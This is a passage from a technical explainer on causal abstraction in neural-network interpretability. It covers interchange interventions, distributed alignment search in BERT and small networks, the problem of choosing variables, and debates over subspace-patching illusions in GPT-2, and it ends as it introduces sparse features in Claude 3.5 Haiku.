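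*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a probabilistic alternative, which assigns probabilities to the choice of variables and to their alternative values. With suitable probabilities, it gives the same results as Halpern's definition. It also checks whether a cause was sufficient for the outcome, which his definition does not require. In a network with backups, a component can meet one requirement without the other, since a backup may be able to produce the answer alone without having contributed to it on the run in question.

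## Logical inference in BERT: from single neurons to groups and directions

What counts as a cause in a network depends on the choice of variables, because substituting one equation into another can make a cause disappear, as in the self-repair example. The variables in the experiments described so far mostly came from the architecture: neurons, attention heads, layers and hidden states. Single neurons often seem a poor choice because a neuron may respond to several unrelated things and a concept may involve many neurons. Changing one neuron would then alter several concepts slightly without changing any of them cleanly.

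Causal abstraction is the main reply to this objection. The neuron-level SCM remains an exact description of the network, and the task is to find a simpler SCM that the network also implements. The simpler model can have variables that people understand, such as whether two objects are the same, as long as the effects of intervening on them match the effects of the corresponding interventions on the network.

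### When a network implements a simpler model

Geiger, Lu and colleagues, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), introduce the idea with a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. One might guess that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. As an SCM, the guess is

S = X + Y
W = Z
O = S + W

This is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model. Testing the guess requires an alignment map, which assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a function τ that translates the group's values into a value of the high-level variable. For example, if a group of neurons G stands for S, then τ turns their activations into the number x + y. Neurons outside all the groups have no counterpart in the high-level model.

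The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network N if intervening and translating commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write the condition as

τ(N_(I←i)(x)) = H_(τ(I←i))(τ(x))

where x is an input and I←i sets the low-level variables I to the values i. On the left, one intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the resulting values. On the right, one translates the input and the intervention first and then runs the high-level model.

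Nobody knows the translation of most activations in advance, but if an activation occurs on some input, experimenters can translate it as the high-level model's value on the same input. They therefore use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on a base input but give a chosen group of neurons, G, the activations it had on a source input. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the high-level model takes S = 9 from the source and W = 3 from the base and returns 12. If G holds the sum S and the network uses it, the same swap in the network must change its output from 6 to 12.

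An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching, but it tests whether the output changes to the value that a hypothesis predicts, while most of the patching experiments on GPT-2 measured how far the output moved. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of these swaps for which the network and the high-level model give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA only measures how often the two models agree on ordinary inputs.

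The adding network also shows why finding x + y among the activations doesn't prove that the network uses it. Suppose the three hidden neurons compute x + y, x + y + z and z, and the output copies the second. A probe then finds x + y in the first neuron without error, but swapping that neuron's value leaves the output at 6 because nothing downstream uses it.

### Quantified sentences

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT's attention uses later positions as well as earlier ones, but each layer depends only on the layer below, so the causal graph still has no loops. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Their dataset combines quantifiers, adjectives, adverbs and negation. For example, the hypothesis "no angry baker eats no bread" contradicts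 the premise "every baker eats no bread".

A program assigned the labels by working its way up a tree. It compared corresponding words in the two sentences, then combined the results into relations between phrases and finally between the whole sentences. In the hardest version of the dataset, the training examples contain only what a simple symbolic model would need to solve the test perfectly. On this version, BERT answered 88.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes text in both directions, and 80.2% for an earlier network whose architecture copied the tree. BERT scored higher without that architecture, so it may have learned something like the tree by itself.

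Geiger and colleagues tested 13 nodes of the tree separately, each with a high-level model that had a single intermediate variable. For the object noun phrases, for example, the model computes the relation between the two phrases from four words (an adjective and a noun in each sentence), then combines that relation with the remaining words to get the answer. The variable could correspond to any of dozens of hidden states in BERT, mostly those above the relevant words, and the researchers tried them all.

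For each node and location, they took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran the swap for all million ordered pairs. They didn't expect a perfect match across all the examples, so they searched for the largest set in which every swap between two members gave the predicted output. At least one swap in the set also had to change the high-level model's answer, since otherwise the variable might play no part.

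The best result was for the relation between the object noun phrases. With this variable placed in layer 4, above the adjective position in the premise's object, the match was perfect on a set of 383 examples. For the other 12 nodes, the largest sets in BERT had between 55 and 214 examples. In the LSTM, no set had more than 25. Probes found the noun-phrase relation in nearly every location tested, while swaps worked in only a few.

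These results show that part of the tree describes BERT's computation on part of the data. They are weaker evidence for the exact grouping of words. Geiger and colleagues also tried removing one or two of the four words or adding another, and every alternative did worse. But adding the noun from the premise's subject still gave a set of 372 examples, 11 fewer out of 1,000. That difference is small when the researchers choose both the location and the set of examples after seeing the results. The requirement that one swap change the answer is also easy to meet in a set with more than 140,000 ordered pairs. The difference between BERT and the LSTM is much larger, but the LSTM failed the task, so one wouldn't expect to find the tree in it.

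### Learning a rotation

Testing locations one by one is slow, and it only finds variables that occupy whole hidden states or separate groups of neurons. In their 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues show how this can miss structure, using a small network that computes AND:

h1 = cos 20° · x1 − sin 20° · x2
h2 = sin 20° · x1 + cos 20° · x2
output "true" if h1 + h2 > 1.8

The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right. Suppose we align h1 with the first input and h2 with the second. With base (0,1) and source (1,1), swapping the first input should make the output true. But swapping h1 gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs false. Rotating the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 exactly, and a swap in the rotated coordinates gives the right output. The network represents the two variables as directions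 in activation space, and each neuron carries some of both.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. For a vector of activations h and a rotation matrix R, the intervention replaces h with

h_new = R⁻¹ (P_0 R h_base + P_1 R h_source1 + … + P_k R h_sourcek)

Each P_j keeps the rotated coordinates assigned to high-level variable j and sets the rest to zero, while P_0 keeps the coordinates assigned to no variable. In other words, the method rotates the activations, copies some coordinates from the source runs, rotates back and lets the network finish. To find R, DAS minimises

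Σ Loss(output of N on b after the swap, output of H on b after the same swap)

where the sum runs over base inputs b and their source inputs, and the loss is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between predicted probabilities and a target. Gradient descent adjusts only R, while the network's weights stay fixed. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

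The main test was hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, then compared three high-level models that also solve it perfectly. These are the best results in the first layer, where guessing would give about 0.50.

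| Intermediate variables in the high-level model | IIA with DAS | Best IIA from searching groups of neurons | IIA of the neuron alignment closest to the DAS one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of w | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Anyone who looked only at groups of neurons would probably have concluded that the network didn't compute the two equalities. In the second layer, the best IIA for both equalities fell to 0.67, perhaps because the network had already begun to combine them.

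The figures are the best of three runs and come from the same swaps on which DAS trained the rotation, so the search could have created the match. To check this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The search therefore probably didn't create the match in the small trained networks, which have 16 or 32 neurons per layer. The concern is greater in large models, where a learned direction can also work by producing activations that no input produces, which is called a subspace illusion.

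A perfect score can be misleading even when the search is sound. The second experiment used BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found an alignment in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation within the coordinates for entailment revealed separate representations of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. Layer 9 apparently stores the words' identities, and later layers compute the relation. Replacing both words also replaces their relation, so the first test would give the same result whether layer 9 stored the words or the relation. The same check on hierarchical equality did not find the identity of w in the coordinates for w = x (IIA 0.51 at best), which suggests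 that this network did store the equality.

### The XOR network in other variables

We can use the XOR network, y = h1 − 2h2, to see how a change of variables affects an intervention. If we define a = h1 − h2 and b = h2, then h1 = a + b, and the output equation becomes y = a − b.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
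| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On these inputs, a is the logical OR of x1 and x2, and b is their AND. The network computes XOR as OR minus AND, so its output is 1 when at least one input is 1 but not both.

Setting b to 0 and setting h2 to 0 give different outputs at input (1,1), even though b and h2 are equal on every input. Both interventions make h2 equal to 0, and they differ only in what they hold fixed. Setting h2 to 0 with h1 fixed at 2 gives y = 2, as before. Setting b to 0 with a fixed at 1 gives y = 1, because h1 = a + b falls from 2 to 1.

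Suppose the high-level model is OR minus AND, with base (1,1) and source (0,1). Replacing AND's value with its source value sets AND to 0 and leaves OR at 1, so the model predicts an output of 1. Only the intervention on b matches this prediction.

If we align h1 with OR and h2 with AND, swapping h2 gives the predicted output for 10 of the 16 pairs of inputs, an IIA of 62.5%. This figure overstates how well the alignment works, because in all ten of those pairs the base and the source have the same value of h2, so the swap changes nothing. All six swaps that do change h2 fail. With a and b as the variables, all 16 swaps succeed. One of them, with base (0,0) and source (1,1), produces the logically impossible combination OR = 0 and AND = 1, for which the network and the high-level model both return −1.

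DAS could not have found this alignment exactly, because it isn't a rotation. Changing b alone moves the pair (h1, h2) along a diagonal, and changing a alone moves it along the h1 axis. These directions meet at 45 degrees, but a rotation keeps the axes at right angles.

We can't conclude that OR and AND are the network's true variables, because another high-level model also describes the network perfectly. This model counts the ones in the input and subtracts twice the AND. For the swap with base (1,1) and source (0,1), it predicts 2 − 2·0 = 2, which is what the network returns when only h2 changes. If we align the count with h1 and AND with h2, this model also has an IIA of 100%. The two models give different outputs for "if AND had been 0" because one holds OR fixed and the other holds the count fixed.

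### Which variables to choose

Philosophers had discussed this problem before anyone applied it to networks. The simplest example in Spirtes's *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* is a pair of particles whose positions never affect each other. If we describe them by the position of the first particle and the gap between the two, pushing the first particle changes both variables. To change its position without changing the gap, we have to move both particles. More generally, Spirtes argues that whether an action manipulates one variable alone depends on the other variables in the chosen set. He raises two questions similar to the one about neurons, asking whether psychologists' traits, such as extraversion, might be mixtures of other traits, and whether brain researchers have grouped small regions into larger ones in the right way.

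Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to linear structural equation models in general. "Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour for things that are green if first observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. It is hard to say exactly what is wrong with this seemingly absurd concept, because someone who grew up with "grue" could define "green" in terms of it. Similarly, h1 and h2 can be defined from a and b as easily as a and b can be defined from h1 and h2. Eberhardt considers whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, might help to choose between equivalent sets of variables.

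Neither ease of intervention nor simplicity gives much reason to prefer one description of the XOR network over the other. Either intervention takes a line or two of code. The equation for a is more complicated than the one for h1, since it takes the difference between two ReLUs, but y = a − b is simpler than y = h1 − 2h2. The machine does compute and store h1 and h2, but not a. That is a good reason to prefer the neurons in an account of the hardware, but a weak one for deciding which algorithm the network implements, because software can store the same information in many ways.

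Some variables are poor choices for a causal model because setting them to a given value can have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), describe a hypothetical study of the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which tends to cause heart disease, and HDL, which tends to prevent it. Total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. The risk of heart disease is then 10% if HDL is the high one and 80% if LDL is. The risk in the population as a whole is about 48%, so setting total cholesterol to medium could lower the risk or raise it.

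A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would only give a result for whatever mixture of the two manipulations its treatment happened to produce. Another treatment with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on heart disease. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error, and concludes that total cholesterol is not a suitable cause in this study. But Spirtes and Scheines also give a version of the example in which the risk is 30% whichever kind is high. Total cholesterol then has a determinate effect on heart disease, though its effect on another disease that depends only on HDL is still ambiguous.

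The same ambiguity explains why h1 fails as a stand-in for OR. OR is 1 when h1 is either 1 or 2. But on input (0,0), setting h1 to 1 gives an output of 1, while setting it to 2 gives 2, so "set OR to 1" is as ambiguous as "set total cholesterol to medium". The variable a avoids this problem because it equals 1 in both cases. In general, the commuting condition requires every way of setting a high-level variable to a given value to have the same effect on the high-level output, so causal abstraction tests for ambiguous manipulations.

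The test rules out bad variables but gives no way to choose between two sets that both pass. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) defends several criteria for choosing variables for causal analysis, within an approach based on interventions. Another criterion, which Woodward has discussed elsewhere, is that a cause should be proportional to its effect. In a well-known example from Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson target, saying that crimson made it peck would be misleading, because it would have pecked at scarlet too. The criterion favours variables that make only the distinctions that matter for the effect.

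Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that such accounts don't constrain the variables enough. Either they fail to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones, or they recommend explanations that are too abstract. The reduced network model that Chattopadhyay and colleagues derived, with only the input and output layers, is an example of the second problem. It passes every test of abstraction but leaves out everything in between. IIA therefore can't be the only standard. Researchers have to begin with a high-level model that would be informative if it were correct, and the score can't justify that choice.

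### Editing equations and grading the match

An intervention on b does not fit the usual definition of an intervention very well. Setting b to 0 while holding a fixed means changing the equations of both neurons, and the new equation for h1 depends on the old ones. If f1 and f2 are the original functions for h1 and h2, the intervention makes the replacement

(f1, f2) → (f1 − f2, 0)

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call such operations interventionals in *Causal Abstraction* (2023; final version 2025). An interventional is a function that takes the old equations and returns new ones. Any invertible recoding of a network's variables defines a set of interventionals. Each one translates the old equations into the new variables, fixes the chosen ones at constants, and translates back.

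Interventionals in general can turn a model into any other model with the same variables, so the theory singles out sets of them that behave like ordinary interventions. In these sets, the order of two interventions on different variables must not matter, and the later of two interventions on the same variable must erase the effect of the earlier one. Setting a to 1 and b to 0 satisfies the order rule, since both orders give h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Mixing the (a, b) and (h1, h2) descriptions can violate it. At input (1,1), if we set a to 1 with b fixed and then set h2 to 0 with h1 fixed, the output is 2, but in the opposite order it is 1.

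Geiger and colleagues propose the term "modular features" for any variables that obey these rules and that an invertible recoding makes available. Neurons, attention heads and perpendicular directions all qualify. The theory leaves open whether directions are enough, as researchers often assume, and also allows curved, non-linear recodings. It covers sparse features too, which come from a separate network trained on the activations without any high-level model. Experiments must then determine whether a given set of features is useful. The drawback of this freedom is that a sufficiently flexible alignment map can match even an untrained network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

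Given the right recoding, three operations turn the network into a high-level model: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For hierarchical equality, the recoding is a rotation of the hidden layer. The operations then drop the coordinates that belong to neither equality, merge the rest into two variables, one for each equality, and reduce each variable's continuous values to true or false.

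Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and in large networks trained on real data it nearly always fails. The theory therefore also defines degrees of faithfulness, which depend on three choices: how to measure the difference between the network's translated state and the high-level model's state, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the results. IIA checks whether the outputs are identical and takes the average. One could instead report the worst case, or test only interventions that matter for safety. Under the same alignment, with h1 and h2 standing for OR and AND, the XOR network scores 62.5% when h2 is swapped between all pairs of inputs, but 0% when only the swaps that change h2 are counted.

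### Confidence in a measured score

Researchers can test every swap in a network with four inputs, but for a language model they have to estimate IIA from a sample. They also tend to watch the results as they come in and stop when the score looks good, or look for more failures of a kind they have already found, which can bias the estimate. Asiaee adds confidence guarantees to such tests. The first step is to define the average that the score estimates by specifying a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions.

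If the number of tests n is fixed in advance and each score lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound due to Hoeffding says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average is within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true one. For 95% confidence and a margin of 0.05, this requires 738 tests. The bound no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking and stops at a convenient moment. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give a range after every test such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the ranges contain the true value. Some of these sequences narrow faster when the scores vary little, which cut the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in the experiments. Researchers may also test suspected failures more often, provided that they give those tests less weight in the average.

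In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer. He then swapped neuron activations between pairs of images and compared the compressed network's answers with the original's. When each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, keeping the neurons with the most variable activations gave a fidelity of 0.990, and 64 tests were enough to establish that the true value was above 0.90. When the chance was 50%, the same compressed network scored 0.689, and none of the other methods he tried came close to 0.90. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of interventions used to measure it.

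For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, restoring a circuit's heads in a corrupted run recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the clean run's behaviour, for circuits of 3 to 13 heads. About 110 tests established that even the three-head circuit recovered at least 90%.

Asiaee distinguishes estimating a score reliably from identifying the right causal structure, and the guarantees cover only the estimate. For the XOR network with h1 and h2 standing for OR and AND, more tests would narrow the range around 62.5%, but they wouldn't lead us to try a and b instead. They also wouldn't help us choose between "OR minus AND" and "the count minus twice the AND", which both score 100%.

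## Patching a subspace: interventions that create states no input produces

IIA counts a swap as a success if the output matches the high-level model's prediction, even if no input could have put the network into the state that the swap created. An SCM permits such swaps because its equations give an output for every setting of the variables. But training adjusts a network only on states that inputs produce. In other states the equations still return a value, such as the 2 that the XOR network never outputs on a real input, and that value may not reflect how the network ordinarily works. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction to patch, because the search selects for any direction that gives the desired output, regardless of how it does so.

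### A direction made of two parts

Let v be a direction in activation space with length 1, and let p be an activation's coordinate along it. Patching v from a source run into a base run gives

h_patched = h_base + (p_source − p_base) · v

and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The patch can only have the intended effect if p differs between the two runs and if moving along v changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that different parts of v can meet these two requirements. One part may track the concept although nothing downstream depends on it, which they call causally disconnected. The other may be able to change the output but have nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs, which they call dormant. Patching either part alone does nothing.

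Their example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x
y = 2·h2 + h3

Here h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant and h3 carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their coordinates along the diagonal v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Patching the diagonal therefore adds (4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0) to the base hidden state.

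| Patched direction | Hidden state | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The outputs alone don't distinguish patching the diagonal from patching h3. Patching the diagonal works because the difference in h1 moves h2 to 2, a value h2 never has on any input. Inputs only produce states of the form (x, 0, x), so patching h3 creates an unreachable state too. The problem with patching the diagonal therefore can't just be that it creates an unreachable state.

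### Name position in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the IOI task. The repeated name can be the first or second of the two names in the opening clause. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this position into the residual stream at the last token, and name-copying heads in layers 9 to 11 use it to find the right name. The feedforward network of layer 8 lies between them, but *Interpretability in the Wild* had found no significant contribution from it.

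The researchers used DAS, which learns a rotation, to find one direction for name position in the activation space of this network's 3,072 hidden neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched each direction between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. A successful patch makes GPT-2 assign the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, so they measured the percentage of the right name's lead that patching removed. Above 100%, the wrong name is ahead on average.

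The hidden neurons affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns their 3,072 values into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer are therefore disconnected, and one can calculate exactly which part of a direction lies in them. The residual stream as a whole has no such dimensions, so there the researchers removed the part of the direction that the three main name-copying heads don't use.

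| Patched activations | Share of the lead removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feedforward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the heads don't use | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

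Most of the feedforward direction's effect depends on a part that cannot affect anything by itself. Patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, even slightly favors the right name. The residual direction passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the name-copying heads' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The most telling result seems to come from a control with random weights. The researchers trained a direction on the activations of a randomly generated feedforward network, patched it, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This removed even more of the lead than patching the direction in the real layer did. The effect therefore seems to depend on where the layer sits rather than on what it has learned. Makelov and colleagues argue that a similar direction probably exists in every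 feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a layer receives the signal, so some direction in it tracks the concept, and its output matrix can write in the direction that the later component uses.

### Editing facts through a dormant route

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction from a prompt about the Colosseum could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patch stopped working when the researchers removed the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole feedforward layer had almost no effect.

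These patches are closely related to ROME, a method for editing facts. ROME adds a matrix abᵀ to a layer's output matrix, so the edited layer computes the activation's coordinate along b and adds that multiple of a to its output. Patching a direction v does almost the same thing, with v in place of b and v's image under the output matrix in place of a. Makelov and colleagues converted ROME edits into interventions on a single direction and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the new answer's probability rose by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible increase.

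This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing found little effect. An edit can work through a previously dormant route, whether or not the layer stores the fact. This isn't a problem for editing, since its purpose is to change the model.

### Whether to call it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that these directions exist but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS. They first apply the test to h3, the direction that is supposed to be sound. The output depends only on 2·h2 + h3, so h3's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a remainder (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change, so h3 would also count as an illusion.

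The calculation is right, but it leaves the remainder at its short length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch the whole direction that it spans. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so h3 passes. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the problem worse, but here it removes the problem. However, the diagonal has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. The test can't distinguish the two directions when the output depends on only one combination of the neurons. GPT-2's matrix preserves 768 combinations, so the test is more informative there.

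Wu and colleagues also doubt the experimental evidence. They interpret an IIA of 4.2%, in a model that gets 91.6% of the answers right, as a failure to find anything. They add that a patch can remove half of the right name's lead without changing any behaviour, for example by lowering its probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads carry the position signal, so patching one component shouldn't be expected to change the answer by itself. The typical effect is also far larger than in Wu and colleagues' example. The right name starts with a lead of about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of that lead lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1.

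The criticism of the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to represent the high-level model "return the source's answer", which fits any network that gets both facts right. The IOI directions don't have this weakness, because the test prompts used new names and a new sentence template.

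When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got nearly the same numbers, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward layer. They also traced the position signal to layer 8's attention, where IIA rose from about 11% before the layer to 69% after it. So the two groups agree almost entirely about what patching these directions does.

Their disagreement is largely about which variables an explanation may use. Define p = h1 + h2 and q = h1 − h2 in the copying network. The output is then

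y = p − q + h3

and on every input it equals x − x + x. Patching the diagonal changes p from 1 to 5 while q and h3 stay at 1, which gives 5. In these variables, the network carries x along three routes, two of which cancel, and the diagonal is as genuine a route as h3. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example. Wu and colleagues think that complex networks generally have several correct descriptions of this kind.

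For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues reply that attention heads and feedforward layers do different kinds of work, so an explanation shouldn't mix their activations freely. They also find it implausible that nearly every layer between two communicating components contains strong signals that happen to cancel. Cancellation alone doesn't rule out an explanation, since the late layers in the Hydra experiments did erase what earlier layers had written, but patching works just as well in a random layer, which has no learned signals to cancel. There is no illusion if the claim is only that patching a direction has a certain effect, but the experiments count heavily against the claim that GPT-2 uses layer 8's feedforward network to pass on the position of a name in an ordinary sentence.

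### How far interventions move activations

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study how often interventions create unnatural states. They first prove that exchanging coordinates between natural states can create an unnatural one. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre as the edge of the disc. Exchanging coordinates is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition.

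A better choice of variables can't always prevent interventions from creating states that no input produces. In the XOR network, OR and AND pass every swap, but no input makes AND true and OR false. The variables in the hypothesis depend on each other, so an experiment that sets them independently has to create that combination.

Grant and colleagues then tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a reconstruction from sparse features. The third is Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. They compared natural and altered activations by the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points in one set would have to move to form the other. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the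 natural ones than a second natural sample was. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

### Harmless and harmful departures

In their account, a departure is harmless if the later computation being studied gives the same result with and without it. In the copying network, moving h1 from 1 to 3 is harmless, but moving h2 from 0 to 2 is not. Whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that leaves a whole layer's output the same can still alter individual products of weights and activations, which matters if the claim is about those products.

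Departures from natural states are harmful if they activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural states. In their example, the score is the sum of three hidden neurons, and a positive score means class A. The two natural states of class A score 0.25 and 0.5, and the two of class B score 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B states gives scores of 0.5 and 0.25. In one of these two cases, the whole score comes from a neuron that is inactive on all four natural states, even though the intervention seems to have isolated what makes a state class A.

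The harm may also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an input that represents context. The altered state still gives A while this input is below 0.75 but switches to C above that, whereas the natural states don't give C until the input exceeds 1.25. Tests that never set the input between those two values would miss the difference, and nobody can test every context.

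As a safeguard, they suggest moving an altered state to the nearest mixture of natural states. In the example, this reduces the score from 0.5 to 0, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural states. But that mixture is the midpoint of the two class A states, and it scores 0 although each of those states scores above 0. The network can treat the average of two natural states differently from either of them.

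### Training patches to stay close

Their proposed remedy adds a term, called the counterfactual latent loss, to the training of the alignment map. For each swap, they average natural activations whose variables have the values that the swap is meant to produce. The loss penalises the distance between the patched activation and this average. Adding this loss with a small weight to Boundless DAS on the 7-billion-parameter model brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

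In a simpler test, they trained a small classifier on artificial activations with two meaningful coordinates and 16 of noise. They compared ordinary DAS with a version of the new term that covers only the meaningful coordinates. The new term reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was nearly perfect either way (0.997 and 0.9988). It also gave higher accuracy when they applied the alignment maps to classes outside the training set. Across 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy, but the runs used three different training objectives, so some of this relationship may reflect other differences between the objectives.

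A smaller distance doesn't guarantee that a patch avoids hidden pathways. The penalty treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and its targets are averages, which can mislead, as the class A example shows. Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to classify departures as harmless or harmful for an arbitrary claim.

### Moving the input

*The Tangled Web They Weave* proposes to suppress a chosen group of neurons by changing the input instead of overwriting activations. Starting from a real input, the method repeatedly takes the smallest step that lowers the group's active neurons at equal rates, and runs the unchanged network again after each step. It stops when the group reaches zero or no further step is possible. An input produces every state along the way, so there is no patch that could activate a dormant route.

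On the XOR network with input (1,1), the smallest input change that brings h2 to 0 is a move to (0.5, 0.5). This also lowers h1 from 2 to 1, so the output becomes 1 instead of the 2 that patching h2 alone would give, which no input can produce. But the change in output from 0 to 1 now combines the effects of both units, since setting h2 to 0 adds 2 and lowering h1 subtracts 1.

This reaches the output by a route that bypasses h2, so it isn't an intervention on h2 in the usual sense. Similarly, lowering the air pressure to lower a barometer's needle could also bring the storm. The method can therefore find links that run against the direction of computation. One test network sorts points in the plane into four quadrants. A second-layer neuron has the value x + y in the upper right quadrant, and suppressing it moves the input down and to the left, which also lowers the first-layer neurons for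 x and y. This produces links from the second layer back to the first, although the network has no such connections. The paper treats a link as evidence that neurons help to represent the same feature. The links show which activations must change together when the input changes, which a patch that holds everything else fixed can't reveal.

The method can't answer several questions about internal variables. Natural direct and indirect effects combine the input of one run with a mediator's value from another, and often no single input produces that combination. The method can't suppress a neuron that is already inactive on all the chosen inputs, so it can't show what would happen without that neuron. Nor can it suppress two neurons together if one is always on when the other is off. In another test network, one neuron equals 2 minus another on some inputs, and trying to suppress both leaves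 those inputs unchanged.

The new method mostly agrees with ordinary circuit discovery methods where they can be compared. In 26 of 32 comparisons on two hand-built networks, the circuit method kept all of the new method's links that a circuit could represent. Only a third to a half of the new method's links could be represented in a circuit, because the others ran backwards or within a layer. The circuit methods also kept 103 connections that the new method lacked, 68 of which started at neurons that were inactive on every input in the set.

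All the tests used networks with seven or eight hidden neurons, and the number of groups to check grows quickly with network size. Staying within reachable states also didn't separate learned structure from accidental structure. For one of the two architectures, in five of twelve pairings of an untrained network with an input set, the untrained network gave more links and higher-order relations than the trained network on the same inputs.

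## Sparse features in Claude 3.5 Haiku: variables taken from a substitute model

Distributed alignment search finds directions that match a hypothesis, so someone first has to guess what the network computes. For a large language model completing an arbitrary prompt, there is often no good guess. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried to avoid the need for one. They trained a second network to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, using units that are easier to interpret, and then drew causal graphs of those units. The graphs were meant to explain Haiku, but strictly speaking they describe the substitute network.

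### More concepts than neurons

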